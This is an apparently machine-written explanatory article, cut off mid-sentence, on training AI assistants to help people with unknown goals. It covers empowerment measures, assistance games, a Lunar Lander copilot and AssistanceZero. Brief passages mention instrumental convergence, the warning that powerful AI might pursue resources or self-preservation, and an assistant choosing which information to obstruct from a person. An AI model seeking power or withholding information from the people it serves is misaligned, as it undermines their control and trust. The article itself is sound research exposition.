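# Assisting others without knowing their goals: training agents to increase another's control instead of a known reward

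## What can an assistant aim for when it cannot see the goal?

Goal-agnostic assistance trains artificial agents to help someone without first working out what that person wants. The assistant earns its reward for increasing the person's influence over what happens next, which the person can then use however they like. The measure of this influence is called empowerment, and three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general drive for animals and robots. Later researchers had agents increase someone else's influence instead of their own, and tried this with simulated helpers, a video game copilot and coding assistants. Most of the evidence so far comes from small simulated environments and a few small user studies.

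*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through one of them, but the robot cannot see which. It could guess from the person's movements, but in the example it guesses B when the person wants C, so it helps with the wrong door. The robot could instead open the doors that would give the person somewhere new to go. These are B and C, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The person can then walk through C even though the robot never learned that C was the goal.

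Opening all four doors would have done no extra good, which is why the idea needs some mathematics. The aim has to be something like increasing the number of different outcomes the person can bring about, rather than the number of doors or actions available. A usable definition must also account for doors that open onto a random room and people who only ever use one door.

The aim also affects who does the work. Du and colleagues describe a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person down the hallway or move the objects so that the person can walk. An assistant that aims to increase the person's influence moves the objects.

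### Two agents and a hidden goal

The setting has two agents, the assistant and the assisted person (in most experiments a simulated one). A state describes everything relevant about the environment at one moment; in the door example, it gives the person's position and which doors are open. At every step, each agent takes an action from its own set, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and both actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function scores outcomes numerically to represent what an agent wants, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

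*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines the setting as a set of states S, action sets A_H for the human and A_R for the robot, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The human's behaviour also depends on their goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make this explicit in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, where the human follows a policy π_h(a | s, g), with g as the goal, and the robot follows a policy π_r(a | s). Because the robot's policy does not depend on g, the robot has to choose one way of behaving that will serve whichever goal the human has.

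The assistant's observations differ between studies. In the gridworld of Du and colleagues, a simulated person walks among heavy blocks that only the assistant can move. The assistant sees the person and the blocks, and assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring cell, but does not know the person's goal or policy. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, likewise exclude everyone's goals from the assistant's observations. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, also withhold the other agent's actions, though their assistant sees how the state changes.

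With the goal in view, the assistant could simply maximise the person's own reward. An assistance game, a cooperative game in which both players share the person's reward function but only the person knows it, treats the missing reward as something to learn about. Goal-agnostic assistance puts a stand-in where the missing reward would be. Du and colleagues write the assistant's reward as

R(s) = R_original(s) + c × (the person's empowerment in s).

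Here R_original covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the stand-in. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) and maximises the discounted sum of its reward over time. Spending a few steps moving a block can therefore increase this sum even if the move doesn't help the person right away, as long as the person will have more influence once the block is gone.

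### Entropy and mutual information

The stand-in comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Two quantities carry most of the weight.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For an outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the worth of one yes-or-no answer. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions single out one of them. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer who always bets on heads seldom gets a surprise.

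Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose someone flips a light switch up or down at random. If the switch works, the lamp has 1 bit of entropy before an observer learns the switch's position and none afterward, so the switch and lamp share 1 bit. If the wire is cut and the lamp flickers on and off at random, the lamp still has 1 bit of entropy, but knowing the switch's position doesn't reduce it, so the mutual information is zero. An observer who watched only the lamp couldn't tell the two cases apart.

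Mutual information is symmetric. I(X; Y) also equals H(X) − H(X | Y), so an observer can learn as much about the switch from the working lamp as about the lamp from the switch. Mutual information alone therefore does not prove control. If someone carries an umbrella whenever it rains, their action shares a good deal of information with the weather but has no effect on it. To measure control, one has to fix the current situation, let the agent choose its action freely, and then observe what follows.

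### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single measure of advantage that would apply to any animal or machine. Their examples are sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status, money in a bank account, and the number of moves available to a player in the board game Othello. In each case, having more means having more options. Counting the available actions does not measure this properly, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results. Their companion paper from the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gives the extreme case of an agent that has no control because its hundred different actions all lead to the same perceived result.

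Their solution treats acting as a form of communication. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions. The environment is the channel. The message arrives as whatever the agent's sensors register n steps later. If the final reading reveals a lot about which actions the agent chose, those actions made a difference. Every channel has a capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve, and Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of this one:

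empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}).

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, S_{t+n} is the sensor reading at the end, and p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over action sequences. The result is measured in bits. It is zero for an agent whose actions don't affect what it senses, and actions with identical effects count as one.

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) = 0 and only H(S) is left. H(S) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals that logarithm. In the door example, if the person may also stay put, there is one outcome with every door shut,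 so empowerment is 0 bits. Opening B makes two outcomes and 1 bit, and opening C as well makes three and about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D too leaves the figure at 1.58.

When actions have noisy outcomes, the standard way to measure control is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, because a simple count usually won't work. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over the actions, shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the measure of control converges.

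An agent's calculated empowerment depends on two choices by the designer. The first is the horizon, n, the number of steps ahead at which the effect is measured. On an open grid, an agent that can stay still or step in four directions can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so increasing n alone raises its empowerment from 2.32 to 3.70 to 5.93 bits. The second choice is what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues placed a pushable box on such a grid. Five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere when the agent's sensor registered only its own position. It rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box when the sensor also registered the box's position, because reaching the same cell with the box in different places then counted as different outcomes. The 2005 definition uses the agent's own sensors, but work on assistance mostly uses the state of the environment, so whoever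 defines the state also decides what counts as influence.

Because of the "max" in the definition, empowerment measures how much influence an agent could have, whatever it actually does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring the state rather than a model of what the human will do. A person need not choose among the four doors in the proportions that maximise the channel's capacity.

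The 2005 definition is also open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. A real person can react to what happens, for example by stepping right after a gust pushes them left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Its value is never lower than that of the open-loop version. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios and the closed-loop version to require much more computation, so most early work kept to open-loop sequences.

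### Effective empowerment and choice

Finding a maximum over everything a person might do is expensive, and an assistant that learns from experience has only examples of what the person did do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* drops the maximum for this reason. It defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between the person's actions and the states that follow, under the policies that the person and the assistant actually use:

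effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t).

Here a_t is the person's action at time t and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with shorter delays more likely than longer ones. The sum also counts the person's influence at later moments. Yang and colleagues use a similar quantity, the mutual information between a fixed number of the person's actions and the state after the last one. At any given state and horizon, effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over a set of policies that includes the person's actual one.

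This change matters because the mutual information between actions and outcomes can never exceed the entropy of the actions. A person who always does the same thing in a given state has zero action entropy there, and so zero effective empowerment, however many other actions are available. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of them holding a key, and they give the key-holder the higher value even if it never chooses to leave. This example fits the 2005 maximum better than it fits their own formula. If the key-holder's policy never involves the key, having it doesn't change the actions taken or the states reached, so the mutual information stays the same.

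*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes an assistant that focuses on the states the person is inclined to seek and ignores the rest, and presents this as an advantage. The drawback is that the assistant also ignores any option nobody has used yet.

Franzmeyer and colleagues simplify further. Their assistant does not see the other agent's actions, so it cannot compute mutual information with them. It can see where the other agent ends up. They define choice as the number or spread of future states the other agent reaches, and of their three estimators the one that matters here is the entropy of the state n steps ahead, H(S_{t+n} | s_t). Its relation to effective empowerment at the same horizon is exact:

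effective empowerment = choice − H(S_{t+n} | Aⁿ, s_t).

The subtracted term is the unpredictability that remains when the actions are known. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the right-hand side as two requirements, one for diverse outcomes and one for outcomes that follow predictably from the action. Choice keeps only the first requirement. This loses nothing in a deterministic world, where the subtracted term is zero.

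Goal-attainment power is defined in terms of goals, unlike these three quantities. It measures how many possible goals a person could reach and how reliably. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its metric on a person's ability to bring about any condition they might want.

### Four rooms

A small example shows how the definitions differ. A person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. The person makes one move, and the outcome is the room they end up in. When everything works, the four actions lead to four distinguishable outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the person picks a door at random, effective empowerment and choice are also 2 bits.

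Now an assistant adds a fifth door, leading to the kitchen, which already had one. Empowerment stays at 2 bits because there are still four rooms. For a person who picks among the five doors at random, effective empowerment and choice fall slightly, to 1.92 bits. The person now ends up in the kitchen two times in five and in each other room one time in five, and an uneven spread has less entropy than an even one.

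Next, take the fifth door away and make the building unreliable. Half the time a door leads to its proper room. The other half, the person ends up in one of the four rooms at random, and that may happen to be the right one. The intended room therefore comes up with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the others with probability 0.125. Once the person has chosen a door, the uncertainty that remains is

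0.625 × log₂(1/0.625) + 3 × 0.125 × log₂(1/0.125) ≈ 0.424 + 1.125 = 1.549 bits.

Each door scatters the person in the same pattern around a different room, so the channel is symmetric. MIT's *Lecture 8*, a set of notes on channel capacity, shows that choosing the inputs uniformly achieves the maximum for such a channel. Empowerment is therefore 2 − 1.549 ≈ 0.45 bits, less than a quarter of what it was.

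A person who picks doors at random still ends up in each room a quarter of the time. Choice, measured as the entropy of the final room, is therefore still 2 bits, the same as in the building that works. The flickering lamp with the cut wire is an extreme version of the same case.

The results are odder for a person who knows what they want. Suppose someone always picks the kitchen door. In the reliable building they always reach the kitchen, so the entropy of the final room is zero. In the unreliable building they reach the kitchen only five times in eight and otherwise end up in a room they don't want, yet the entropy is higher, at 1.55 bits.

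| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Choice (entropy of the final room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable doors, person picks at random | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth door into the kitchen, person picks at random | 2 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Four unreliable doors, person picks at random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Four reliable doors, person always picks the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four unreliable doors, person always picks the kitchen | 0.45 | 0 | 1.55 |

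(All values in bits, for a single move.)

Outcomes can therefore vary widely without the person controlling them. If an assistant that could repair the doors were rewarded for choice, it would gain nothing by repairing them for the person who picks at random and would lose reward by repairing them for the person who always wants the kitchen. For the person who picks at random, effective empowerment drops when the doors are faulty, but for the person who always wants the kitchen, it is zero whether or not the doors work. Only the 2005 maximum drops in both cases, and it is the hardest of the three measures to compute.

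Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude the extreme case of a person who always picks the kitchen. They assume that the assisted agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability but keeps some chance of choosing any of them. This gives its actions a little entropy, but the problem remains because an agent that strongly prefers one room still has low choice when the doors work and higher choice when they don't. How much this matters in practice depends on how noisy the environment is. When empowerment takes too long to compute, Du and colleagues also use a measure of spread, the variance of the final states in random trial runs. They acknowledge that this measure relies on the noise being roughly the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions.

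### The intuition under test

All three quantities rest on the idea that when the goal is unknown, it makes sense to provide things that are useful for many goals. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't compared how their lives might go with and without it. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues had already offered much the same advice as a rule of thumb: people who do not know what to do should choose whatever leads to more status, power, money and control.

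The same idea applies when an assistant helps someone else. If the person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms, each room the assistant opens raises the chance that they can reach the one they want by 25 percentage points. Adding a second door to a kitchen that is already open doesn't change that chance. The assistant can calculate this without guessing which room the person wants.

Franzmeyer and colleagues connect this to instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources or staying alive. Writers on AI safety usually raise it as a warning about what powerful machines might do. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use it to argue that if nearly everyone needs to achieve these intermediate goals, an assistant that helps with them, or at least doesn't interfere,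 will be useful to nearly everyone. They suggest that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these subgoals, since it includes staying alive, keeping resources that later actions require, and holding options open.

They support this with a theorem that Turner and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorem concerns two actions, one of which opens up a set of futures that contains a copy of everything the other opens up, and more. For most ways of assigning rewards to those futures, the action with the larger set is more likely to be optimal. For example, if a corridor to the left leads to one room, a corridor to the right leads to three, and all four rooms have values drawn at random from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four. But the theorem is about averages over many possible reward functions, and any particular person has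 only one, so someone who wants the room on the left gains nothing from the other three.

Those results concern an agent's options for itself. Assistance requires a further assumption, that options one agent creates for another will be worth as much to the recipient as options the recipient would have sought out. Du and colleagues make this assumption when they write that raising a person's empowerment makes it easier for them to reach whichever goal they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) makes it for assistants built on language models, on the grounds that getting people quickly to states with many choices favours broadly useful actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who are the most cautious, expect that enabling such subgoals has the highest chance of success when the assistant has no other information about someone's preferences, but they offer no guarantee in the worst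 case.

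## How does this differ from inferring the goal or training on success?

An assistant can usually learn something about what a person wants by watching them. Someone who walks towards a door probably wants to go through it. Two other approaches use this information and keep the person's own goal as the objective. In goal inference, the assistant estimates the goal from the person's behaviour and then helps with it. In training on success, the assistant practises with people whose goals it never sees and earns a reward whenever they succeed. The assistance game formally describes the problem that both approaches try to solve.

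### The assistance game

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an early version, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and then takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal and may do nothing on its turn. The person follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and the goal and need not be good, so the assistant can treat the person as part of the environment.

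Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Their game has the states, the two sets of actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor of the usual two-agent setting, and adds three things:

- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ stands for one thing the person might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
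- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and parameter before play begins.

At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward. Both also know the function R and the prior, so the only thing the assistant lacks is the value of θ. It can learn about θ from what the person does. If b(θ) is its current belief and π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with parameter θ takes action a, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

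b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal, so the assistant does not need to store the rest of the history.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method of working out a reward function from behaviour, treats the person as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person may do better by teaching the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But from two staples the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5. If it began with all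 values equally likely, its best guess is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that the two are about equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Solving such games exactly is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that their version is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is deterministic, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the hard cases in their proof are unusual, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also studied an easier version in which the assistant offers help with one action at a time. The person gains a point if the offer suits them and ignores it without penalty if it doesn't.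 In this version, a simple assistant that looks only one step ahead scores, on average, at most as many points below an assistant that knows the goal as there are bits of entropy in the goal. With 1,024 equally likely folders, that limit is 10 points.

### Two levers

Goal inference and empowerment can lead an assistant to make different choices. For example, a person is in a hall with four locked rooms and wants to enter one of them. The assistant can pull one of two levers, once. Lever 1 opens three of the rooms, and lever 2 opens the fourth.

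If each room is equally likely to be the goal, lever 1 succeeds with probability 0.75 and lever 2 with probability 0.25. Empowerment is also higher with lever 1. Counting the hall, the person can end up in four places after lever 1, or 2 bits, and two after lever 2, or 1 bit.

Now suppose the fourth room is the kitchen and it is lunchtime, so the prior gives it a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Lever 2 then succeeds with probability 0.7 and lever 1 with probability 0.3, so an assistant that infers the goal pulls lever 2. Empowerment is still 2 bits for lever 1 and 1 bit for lever 2, because the formula doesn't include the prior. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore pulls lever 1 and fails with probability 0.7.

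Effective empowerment favours the wrong lever here, even though it takes account of how the person behaves. Suppose the assistant has records of someone who wants the fourth room on 70 per cent of visits and stays in the hall whenever the room they want is locked. After lever 1, this person ends up in the hall with probability 0.7 and in each open room with probability 0.1, which gives 1.36 bits. After lever 2, they end up in the fourth room with probability 0.7 and in the hall otherwise, which gives 0.88 bits. Lever 1 scores higher, although this person mostly wants what lever 2 provides.

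Go back to the uniform prior and let the person move before the assistant does. They take a step towards the fourth door. People who want that room do this with probability 0.8, and people who want another room do it with probability 0.1. The belief in the fourth room becomes

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.275 ≈ 0.73.

The inferring assistant switches to lever 2. As long as the person can still reach any open room within the horizon, the step changes neither empowerment figure, so the other assistant still pulls lever 1.

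This result depends on the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1. If the only corridor runs past the fourth door, everyone takes that step whatever their goal, so it gives no information about which door they want. An assistant that still uses those likelihoods will switch to lever 2 and succeed a quarter of the time instead of three quarters. The empowerment assistant can't make this mistake because it doesn't need the likelihoods.

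Such errors also occur in experiments. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people chose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they were still learning, and an assistant tried to improve their results. With the correct model of how people learn, the assistant helped all four kinds of suboptimal learner. When it assumed that people already knew the best option and only slipped occasionally, some learners did worse than with no assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* cites the risk of a slightly wrong reward function as a reason to leave the reward out.

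### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

The levers also show why an assistant that is uncertain about θ might hold back. If it pulls at once under the uniform prior, it succeeds with probability 0.75. If it first waits to see whether the person steps towards the fourth door, it can pull lever 2 when they do and lever 1 when they don't. It then succeeds with probability

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.875.

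If waiting delays the outcome by one step, it is better than acting at once only when the discount factor is above about 0.86. Asking the person and getting an honest answer would raise the chance of success to 1, a gain of up to 0.25 over acting at once. Nobody has to program the assistant to ask or wait, because both follow from maximising a reward it doesn't fully know.

Shah and colleagues (2020) argued that an assistance game has an advantage over learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards because one policy does both, so the assistant can choose its actions partly for what it will learn. They also showed that once the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a planning problem for one agent with partly hidden information. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), agents learned tasks by interacting freely with a partner, and during training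 they began to seek information and answer questions.

An assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask people what their goals are. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* counts this as an advantage, since questions interrupt people and can become a burden. But in the lever example, a single question would have prevented every failure.

The two approaches are most alike in keeping options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the assistant learns the true reward only after some delay. Until then, its best policy balances earning reward under its current beliefs against staying able to do well under the other reward functions that might turn out to be right. The second aim looks much like empowerment, except that the options belong to the assistant and person together, and each option is weighted by how likely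 the person is to want it.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting when the goal is uncertain, using a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One assistant picked the action that was best on average across all the goals it considered possible, weighted by how likely each goal was. The other drew one goal at random, with likelier goals drawn more often, and followed the best plan for it. When the quickest route to the most likely gem would put another gem out of reach, the averaging assistant kept both reachable, while the sampling assistant could close one off. But in a problem where the goal estimates were wrong, the averaging assistant failed and the sampling assistant sometimes helped by luck.

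All this assumes that both players can see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that when each player sees only part of the state, even an assistant with exactly the person's goals has to choose which information to pass on and which to obstruct.

### Training on success

Goal inference needs a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without both. They trained a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site with three thrusters. The site moves at random from game to game. The pilot can see it and the copilot can't, but the copilot does see the pilot's control inputs. Its reward has two parts:

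R = R_general + R_feedback.

The general part of the reward penalises things that are bad for any pilot, such as speed and tilt. The feedback part is a large bonus for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the area. The copilot receives this feedback without ever learning the rule behind it. Du and colleagues' reward for assistance also has two parts, but it uses a calculated empowerment score in place of Reddy and colleagues' feedback on the person's success.

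The copilot treats the pilot's input as one more sensor reading. Over many games, it learns the value of each action given the state and that input. If a push to the left tends to come before successful landings on the left, the copilot learns to steer left without representing a landing site as a goal. It also has to leave the pilot in control, since people can't steer well if the craft ignores them. So it discards actions whose estimated value is too far below the best one and takes the remaining action closest to the pilot's. A parameter α sets how far below the best an action's value can be before the copilot discards it.

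Reddy and colleagues first tested this with simulated pilots. A "laggy" pilot, which repeated its previous action 85 per cent of the time, landed successfully in 15 per cent of games alone and 29 per cent with the copilot. The copilot also cut the pilot's crash rate from 75 to 19 per cent. On its own, the copilot succeeded in under 3 per cent of games because it had no way to find the landing site. The pair still did far worse than a skilled pilot, who landed 72 per cent of the time.

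Twelve people then played an easier version of the game, 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with it, though some found it inconsistent and thought it stabilised the craft too readily. Four more people flew a real quadrotor, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object they knew but the copilot didn't. They also did better with the copilot, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was so small.

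The copilot adapts to whoever it trains with, so it can fail with someone else. One simulated pilot only signalled the direction of the landing site and never fired the main engine. A copilot trained with this pilot landed successfully in 46 of their 100 games together. A copilot trained with the laggy pilot never landed successfully when paired with the signalling pilot.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a copilot that was given the set of possible landing sites and an approximately correct model of the laggy pilot, neither of which it normally has. With this information, Bayesian goal inference worked much better than learning from raw inputs. They recommend using such a model whenever one is available.

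With the two levers, an assistant trained on success would learn to behave like the one that infers the goal, provided its training partners resembled the person it later serves. It would learn to choose lever 2 after a step towards the fourth door and lever 1 otherwise. It would also learn the lunchtime habit. But to train it, someone has to report many times whether the person got into the right room.

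| Approach | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Possible goals and a prior; a model of how people act for each goal; a model of the environment | The state and the person's actions so far |
| Training on success | People to practise with, real or simulated; a report of success or failure | The state and the person's current input |
| Increasing empowerment | A way to estimate what the person can bring about, or recordings of what they did and what followed; a horizon | The state |

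### Is empowerment a special case?

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment is a proxy for the person's reward. It cites *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* for this, but that paper presents assistance games and empowerment as two separate lines of work.

Replacing the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) in an assistance game with the person's empowerment removes θ from the reward. The result still looks like an assistance game, but nothing is hidden from the assistant. The assistant therefore has no belief about θ to update, and no reason to ask or wait for more information about what the person wants.

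The game also requires both players to maximise the shared reward, but someone who wants the fourth room is not trying to maximise their own empowerment. They would lock the other three doors if that opened the fourth. Fern and colleagues' version is better suited to this because it lets the person follow any policy. Effective empowerment raises a further difficulty because it depends on both agents' policies, so its value in the same state can change as the assistant learns, whereas the game fixes R before play begins.

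The claim is more defensible if it is about which action ranks highest. Suppose that every outcome is equally likely to be the goal and equally valuable if it is, that the assistant will learn nothing more before it acts, and that the person can reliably reach any outcome left open. The chance of success is then proportional to the number of open rooms, and empowerment is the logarithm of one more than that number, because the hall also counts. Both increase when another room opens, so the same lever is best under both measures.

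Even then, the logarithm can lead the assistant to choose the less helpful lever when a lever works only some of the time. One lever might open all four rooms with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, while another always opens two. The first gives the person a 60 per cent chance of getting where they want to go, and the second gives 50 per cent. But average empowerment is 0.6 × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.39 bits for the first and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for the second, so an assistant that maximises empowerment picks the second lever and the person succeeds less often. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does prove a link between effective empowerment and reward, under further assumptions, but "special case" is too strong as a general statement. Empowerment is a stand-in that agrees with the assistance game when the assistant knows nothing about the goal and the options are simple enough to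 count.

### Goal inference with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years the main practical argument against assistance games was that nobody could solve them outside toy problems. Earlier experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) worked with about 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

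Laidlaw and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the shared reward, which amounts to training on success with very frequent feedback. This barely worked, and even after some adjustments the best version built only 7 per cent of the house. Early in training the assistant could not yet predict what the house looked like, so most blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned to build little or nothing. The reward was also noisy, because much of it depended on what the simulated person did.

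Laidlaw and colleagues' own method separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network reads the history of play and produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action and a prediction of the goal. The goal prediction can handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals because it gives the probability of each of ten block types at each position instead of listing whole houses. The designers train this prediction on the true blueprints, which they gave to the simulated builder. The assistant then plans by tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaZero. It simulates sequences of its own actions, uses the network to predict how the person will respond and how much reward will follow, and trains its policy towards the sequences with high predicted reward. With the same simulated builder as before, this assistant built 27 per cent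 of the house and cut the builder's work from 200 block actions to 158. It did equally well when they switched off the search after training, so the gain didn't come from extra computation during play.

The method still needs a realistic simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of human builders with the recordings. Models trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. One finished 79 per cent of the house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and it served as the training partner for the final assistant.

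In the user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it in random order alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with the new assistant than alone. Participants particularly liked how the new assistant responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

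This is strong evidence that having many possible goals doesn't by itself rule out goal inference. However, the goals had a lot of structure. They were all houses from one collection, so the assistant had a good idea of what a roof or a foundation looks like before the person placed any blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar method for coding assistants, with a set of tests as the hidden goal. That would require a realistic collection of tasks and a simulated programmer, whereas an empowerment method needs no list of tasks.

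### What can be proved about inference

Two papers from July 2026 address the other old complaint, that assistance games come without usable guarantees. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, possibly a new one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. The person's actions have no agreed meaning at first, so the two have to develop one through play.

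The number of possible pairs of policies grows exponentially. With only four preferences and four actions for each side, there are already 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get around this by showing that the problem has diminishing returns, meaning that each further response the assistant might give adds less when many useful ones are already available. Problems of this kind have fast approximate solutions. In their scheme, the person's side plans a pair of policies from past preferences and acts out its own half. It rarely changes the plan, so the assistant has time to learn by trial and error which response works best after each action.

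Over many rounds, the two earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Reducing the bound on any shortfall from this fraction tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if they agree on a shared codebook beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers expect.

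The guarantee requires the person to follow the prescribed algorithm too and the assistant to see the reward after every round, so it's unclear how well it applies to real people. Because the assistant sees the reward, the method is in that respect as similar to training on success as it is to goal inference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single action by the person is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

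Suppose the person wants A but the robot starts out only 20 per cent confident in it. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

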